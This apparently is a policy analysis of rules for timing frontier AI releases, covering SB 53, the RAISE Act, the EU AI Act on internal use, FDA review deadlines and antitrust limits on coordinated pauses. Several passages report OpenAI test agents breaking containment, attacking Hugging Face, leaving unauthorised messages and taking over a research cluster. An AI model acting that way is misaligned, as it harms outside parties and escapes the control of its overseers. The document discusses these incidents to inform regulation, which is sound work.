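New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same rules on internal use and the same definition of an incident as SB 53. It gives developers only 72 hours to file most reports and requires large developers to register with the state, but it lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections. It wasn't in force during the summer.

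OpenAI now wants SB 53 to cover models during training and testing. Its proposed definition of a serious incident, quoted by The Next Web, covers conduct that could breach an outsider's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would include the attack on Hugging Face but not the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, which was arguably just as strong a warning. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident if the governor hadn't vetoed it.

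### Does the EU's AI Act apply?

The AI Act is less explicit about internal use than SB 53. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, so whether they cover internal use depends largely on whether that use can count as placing the model on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo for the testing organisation Apollo Research, examines the arguments on both sides.

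| Question | For coverage | Against coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Is a model on the market if only its developer uses it? | A recital (an explanatory note in the Act) treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service | The main text mentions own use only for systems. The same recital exempts some purely internal processes |
| Is work on the next model exempt as research? | The exemption covers only models made and used solely for scientific research, and a commercial product is another purpose | The Act doesn't define scientific research, so the Commission could include very large AI projects |
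| Is testing exempt? | The exemption for testing ends once the company puts the model to use | It covers research, testing and development before that point |
| Does it matter where the company uses the model? | Use by staff in the EU, or use there of what the system produces, may be enough | The definition of own use applies only to use "in the Union" |

Pistillo favours applying the EU AI Act to internal deployment. To separate exempt research from product development, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) borrows from EU chemicals law, which treats work as scientific research if it uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. Scaling up a factory process counts as product development. By analogy, a small model built to study deception would be exempt, but a large one that helps to write the next commercial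 model would not. The memo acknowledges that the Commission may disagree.

The exemption for testing matters more to the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but nobody has settled whether it covers a sealed test that a model turns into a real-world one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" in such cases. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case.

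OpenAI has a good argument that the exemption applies to its research model, which was under test and which it never planned to sell. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already a commercial product. If OpenAI was selling it in Europe by then, the company would find it much harder to avoid the duty to manage risks throughout a model's life.

The European Commission has begun to test these questions. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly handed over documents voluntarily, but its AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), though the Commission says only that it is assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly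 sales, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue.

### What regulators can't see

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in laws on internal use. One is unclear scope, as in the dispute over the AI Act. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in 2025, has a more basic problem. It would ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access, so a developer could use a model internally for years without breaching the ban.

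Another gap is that small changes add up between fixed checks, and inside a company no launch prompts a fresh assessment.

Regulators still depend on companies for information about internal models. A public model attracts complaints, press coverage and independent research, but outsiders may not know that an internal one exists. The federal bill would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Under the EU's Code of Practice, regulators mainly get a general safety policy for internal models, because the detailed reports are due when a model goes on the market.

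The Hugging Face incident shows how little a periodic summary might reveal. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message on 12 May, and the alarm that led to the investigation came on 19 July, 68 days later. A summary sent in mid-June would probably have left the problem out, because the people responsible for security didn't yet understand it.

### How much misuse needs a release?

Supporters of a release rule can reply that most people who want a model's help with fraud, hacking or a biological weapon don't work at AI companies, so they usually have to get access to the model first. METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many of these harms, and considers such testing probably necessary but insufficient.

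Risk also depends on the number of users. When OpenAI repeated its hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. If a task without those protections is 100 times as dangerous as one with them, 10,000 unprotected tasks inside the company carry as much risk as a million public ones, and a popular product completes a million tasks quickly. This comparison overstates the risk from ordinary use, because few customers request tasks like those in the test, but it also leaves out people who try to defeat the safeguards.

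A release gate therefore prevents one kind of harm, though a fixed delay only postpones it. An attacker who has to wait eight weeks can carry out the same attack in the ninth, unless defenders have fixed their software or the developer has improved its safeguards by then.

### Which harms a delay would change

This table assumes that a rule delays public release for some weeks but leaves research, internal use and limited access alone.

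| Harm | Effect of the delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crime by people who buy access | Reduces it for a time | They can't use the new model yet |
| Removal of safeguards from downloadable weights | Reduces it for a time | The public doesn't have the weights |
| Flaws that hurt ordinary users | Reduces it if testers find the flaws | Some flaws appear only in wide use |
| Damage by agents during tests | Leaves it alone, or worsens it | The tests happen before release, and there may be more of them |
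| Flaws passed to later models | Leaves it alone, or worsens it | Research continues, perhaps with more chips |
| Theft of the weights | Leaves it alone, or slightly worsens it | Stealing the model is worth more while nobody can buy it |
| Misuse by employees | Worsens it | Insiders have a stronger model than most other people for longer |
| Power held by a few people | Worsens it | The public knows less and has weaker tools |

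More testing could cause more accidents. Six of 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that doubled its tests during a delay could expect twice as many break-ins unless it also contained its agents better. The first camp could plausibly reply that a company under less pressure to launch would take more care over containment, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic blamed a launch date for what went wrong.

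Limited access could soften the last two effects in the table, but every organisation that joins adds employees who could misuse the model.

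## Forms a release-timing rule could take

How much good a release delay does depends on what happens while everyone waits, and the design of the rule largely settles that. Lawmakers who want to slow public releases have at least five designs to choose from:

| Design | What starts the clock | Who can stop or extend it | Pressure it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum testing period | The developer registers a finished model | Nobody, unless the law lets a regulator add time | Cutting tests below the minimum |
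| Government review window | The developer submits a model | The agency, if it may ask for more time or refuse | Cutting the tests that the agency checks |
| Cap on releases | The developer's previous release | Nobody | Answering every rival launch with another one |
| Common launch dates | The calendar | The agency that sets the dates | Launching a few days before a rival |
| Release on safety evidence | Nothing, since the developer applies when it has the evidence | Whoever judges the evidence | Skipping tests to launch sooner |

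The first two designs make each model wait, while a cap limits how often the public gets a new one.

### Lag and cadence

Suppose a firm finishes a better model every six weeks, and an agency reviews each one for 30 days. Each model comes out 30 days later than it otherwise would, but the firm still releases one every six weeks because it builds the next model during the review.

Under a cap of two releases a year, the firm can sell its newest model on the day it finishes it, but then has to wait 26 weeks before releasing another. It finishes four more models in that time, so each release is about four internal models ahead of the previous one.

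| | 30-day review | Two releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time between public releases | 6 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Internal steps in each public step | 1 | About 4 |
| How far the public trails the firm's newest model | One model, for 30 days in every 42 | Between none and four models |
| The same, if the firm finishes a model every 3 weeks | One or two models | Between none and eight models |

The last row shows that if progress doubles in speed, the same 30-day delay holds back twice as much capability. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that METR has found the length of software task an AI system can complete by itself doubles roughly every four months. If that progress is smooth, 30 days is a quarter of a doubling, so the firm's own staff can use a model that handles tasks about 19 per cent longer than the public's model can. At twice the speed, 30 days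 is half a doubling, and the difference is 41 per cent. Just before each release under the cap, the firm's model could handle tasks 2.8 times as long as the public's, or eight times as long at double speed.

If AI progress doubled in speed, a regulator would have to cut a 30-day review to 15 days to keep the gap between frontier research and released products constant. Testers would then have half the time to examine an equally large advance. Keeping the review at 30 days would preserve their testing time but let the gap grow.

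Release reviews don't hold up work on the next model, so their delays don't accumulate, unlike the 14-day waits that Häggström added up. After six 30-day reviews, the sixth model is still only 30 days late.

Anthropic averaged 26 days between launches in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would make 14 launches a year, and a cap of two a year would stop 12 of them. Its safety staff would have far fewer launches to prepare for, but each one would bring the public a much bigger jump in capability, which *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against.

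### How firms would get round them

A minimum testing period is easy to cheat if the clock can start on an unfinished model. Under a 30-day rule, a firm could register a half-trained model on 1 March, keep training it, and put it on sale on 31 March without any testing of the version that customers get. The regulator can prevent this by recording a digital fingerprint of the registered version and restarting the clock whenever the model changes. But if a tester finds a flaw on day 25, the firm then has to wait another 30 days after fixing it, so managers may prefer not to hear about small flaws. Exempting repairs from the restart solves that problem, provided someone can distinguish repairs from improvements.

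Even an honest firm has little reason to test for longer than the minimum, as the two-firm example showed.

A review window makes firms race to submit models for review instead of racing to release them. If the agency takes models in order of arrival, firms will submit them before they are ready, to hold a place in the queue. The FDA partly addresses this problem by starting its ten-month clock for a new drug 60 days after submission, which gives staff time to turn away incomplete applications.

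The queue could also be long. At one frontier release every eight days, Segreto's figure for 2026, an agency that took 30 days per review would be reviewing about four models at any time. If it had staff to review only three at once, it would finish one every ten days and fall behind by about nine models a year. By the end of the first year, a new model would wait an extra three months for its review to start.

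When an agency can't finish a review on time, the outcome depends on the rule's default. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require government evaluation before release, but the evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. If the agency had staff for three models instead of four, about a fifth of all models would be released without a finished review. Khan writes that such a gate binds "in proportion to" the agency's capacity. Anthropic's framework from the same month would let the government block or reverse a release, so an understaffed agency might instead hold up every model, as the EPA does with chemicals.

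Nobody outside the process can check how the current American review handles these points, because the government hasn't published its rules. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill for a civilian-led system, argues that this work belongs where "it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026).

Under a cap on releases, a firm would label as many changes as it could "updates" and split new models into pieces too small to count, which brings back all the problems of defining a new model. Firms would also save a release to answer a rival's launch, so they would still be watching one another. But the cap would give firms a good reason to test a model properly before launching it, because they couldn't replace a bad one for six months.

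Common launch dates address a weakness of the minimum testing period, under which a firm that finishes training a week early still launches a week early. If firms may launch only on four fixed days a year, 13 weeks apart, a firm that is ready one week before its rival will usually launch on the same day. One time in 13, though, a launch date falls between them, and the faster firm has the market to itself for 13 weeks. Its average lead is therefore still one week (one-thirteenth of 13 weeks).

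Whether common dates help depends on what the firms are competing for. If they want attention on launch day, a week's lead is worth much less than before, because it gets a firm an earlier date only once in 13 times. If they want the most weeks with the best model on sale, being faster is as valuable as before, on average, and all the pressure falls in the days before each date. A firm that is one week short of finishing its tests can gain 13 weeks by skipping them. Reviewers would also have about 11 models due on the same day.

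A rule that ties release to safety evidence is the only one of the five forms that a firm can't satisfy by waiting. It also comes closest to what Amodei meant by pacing in September, when he wrote that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had. But the rule only works if the evidence is meaningful. OpenAI's blueprint covers cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, loss of control, and self-improving AI. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure the last two, and that the government would develop the methods together with the firms being tested.

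A rule that requires evidence before release becomes a ban with no end date if nobody knows how to produce that evidence. If regulators instead accept whatever tests exist, firms will train their models to pass them. Even with a good standard, firms will still race to meet it first.

Lifland and colleagues would begin limits on AI development with the simplest rule and move towards more effective rules that are harder to administer. Lawmakers could do the same with releases, starting with a minimum testing period, which requires little more than a date and a fingerprint of the model. Evidence requirements could then replace the testing period for one danger at a time, as the tests improve.

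### What deadlines did to drug reviews

A review window needs a time limit, or the wait can go on indefinitely. But a limit also puts pressure on the reviewers, and the best evidence of the effects of that pressure comes from the FDA.

Until 1992 the FDA had no binding time limits for reviewing new drugs. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for deciding most applications within a set time. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

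In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter (who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*), Zucker and Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They found that 14 per cent of the drugs approved near a deadline later received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, or came off the market for safety reasons, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

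The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" of the warnings but said many were also missing from the agency's own records. He published the raw data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of the 226 others.

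That is about 13 drugs against 11, so a few classification errors could change the ratio considerably. The correction lowered it from nearly five to three. Still, if deadlines made no difference, a gap as large as the corrected one would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000.

A more serious objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they might pile up near the deadline and cause more trouble later even if nobody hurried. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) partly answers this by examining the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. For the most urgent drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the chance of approval in month six was about eight times what it was in month four, and it dropped sharply after the deadline. There was no such peak before 1992. When the deadline for ordinary drugs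 moved from twelve months to ten in 1997, the peak moved with it, so the deadline clearly affected when the FDA made its decisions.

They then compared the later histories of 337 drugs, allowing for the disease each drug treated and how new it was. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Comparing them with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed gave similar results, which makes it less likely that difficult drugs alone explain the difference. The study is observational, though, and withdrawals are rare enough that the withdrawal figure is very uncertain.

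Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the last stage of a review, when staff have to settle the warnings on the label and the plan for managing risks. They say an agency might accept that harm because a missed deadline is obvious at once and costs money, whereas the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and appears years later. They acknowledge that deadlines may do more good than harm overall, since patients also get useful drugs sooner.

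The same could happen to people reviewing AI models under a 30-day limit, especially if their budget depends on meeting it, though a bad decision about a popular model might at least be noticed within weeks. An agency could reduce the pressure by reporting how many approvals it gives in the last few days before the deadline. It could also extend a review when it publishes a reason, but every extension makes the wait harder to plan for.

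### When companies set the dates themselves

If AI companies agreed on launch dates among themselves, without legislation, the agreement could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually judge an agreement between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against its harms. But they normally treat an agreement to limit output as illegal in itself ("per se"), whatever its justification, and a joint delay closely resembles one.

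How much risk the companies run depends on the form of the arrangement. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) considers four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

| How companies come to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
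| They sign a contract with one another | High, because a court may treat it as an output limit |
| Each signs separately with the same auditor | In between, since one firm's failed test still stops the others |
| A law requires it | None |

A workable agreement needs firm commitments, notice to rivals, compliance checks, and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that all of these also help prove in court that an illegal agreement existed.

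Safety may not be much of a defence either. An American engineers' association once banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Anthropic's Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's Altman replied that his company didn't need to wait for an exemption, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google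 DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the users don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for rules. They say that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less. The case may well fail, because publicly agreeing with an essay is very different from signing a contract with dates in it. But such statements led to a lawsuit in only six days, and a real timetable would give plaintiffs far more evidence.

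Courts have reason to be suspicious of AI companies agreeing to delay releases. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) lists release dates, along with prices, among the things these companies could collude on. New models often bring price cuts, so companies could use a shared delay to keep charging more for old ones without running any extra tests.

An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad one, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the idea a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed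 an exemption, though many wanted the government to publish guidance or review particular agreements quickly.

A law avoids most of the antitrust risk, because a company that delays a release on government orders isn't conspiring with its competitors. But the law or an agency has to set the dates. If the companies worked out a timetable among themselves, they would again need an antitrust exemption.

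### Urgent fixes and early access for defenders

A plan approved in advance can cover routine repairs but not every emergency, such as a model already on sale suddenly revealing customers' private data.

A sensible exception for emergency fixes would let the developer release the fix first and tell the regulator within a day what it had changed and why. The regulator could then reverse the change if it wasn't a fix. To stop developers from hiding a new model inside a security update, the law could set the same limits on test scores for emergency fixes as for changes approved in advance. If the only fix were a more capable model, the developer would have to go back to an older version or switch off the faulty feature until it could release the new model. Under a cap on releases, an emergency fix shouldn't count toward the cap, or developers would hesitate to make one.

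Defenders need a different exception, because they want to use the new model before criminals get it. A delay helps them only if it lasts long enough for repairs to reach the machines at risk. If a hospital installs updates every 90 days, a repair that is ready on the first day of a 30-day head start has only about a one-in-three chance of being installed in time. Lengthening the delay may therefore help defenders more than giving early access to more of them.

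Early access can also raise antitrust problems. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, argues that Project Glasswing let some of the world's most powerful firms secure their systems before rivals could, and that a court might see this as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders. It also raises concerns about so many large firms sharing technical information privately. Publishing the conditions for joining would help, but every new member makes a leak more likely.

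### Models that nobody can recall

Because nobody can recall downloaded weights, a rule that suits a hosted service can be far too weak for a downloadable model.

The difference between hosted and downloadable models matters most when a review runs out of time. Letting a hosted model go on sale may be tolerable, because the agency can finish its review and order changes later. For a downloadable model, the safer default is to wait for the agency's decision, at least when the model is strong enough to do serious damage. Requiring evidence also makes more sense than a fixed delay for downloadable models. Testers should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them.

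A developer could also offer the model as a hosted service for, say, 60 days before it publishes the weights. Wide use would expose some faults while the developer could still correct them. Hosted use would reveal much less about what people could do after retraining the model on their own computers. A small developer also might not be able to afford the hosting.

Hosted models can also end up as downloadable ones. Just Security describes how Chinese laboratories distilled closed American models and released the results as open-weight models. An American regulator could withdraw the originals but could do nothing about the copies.
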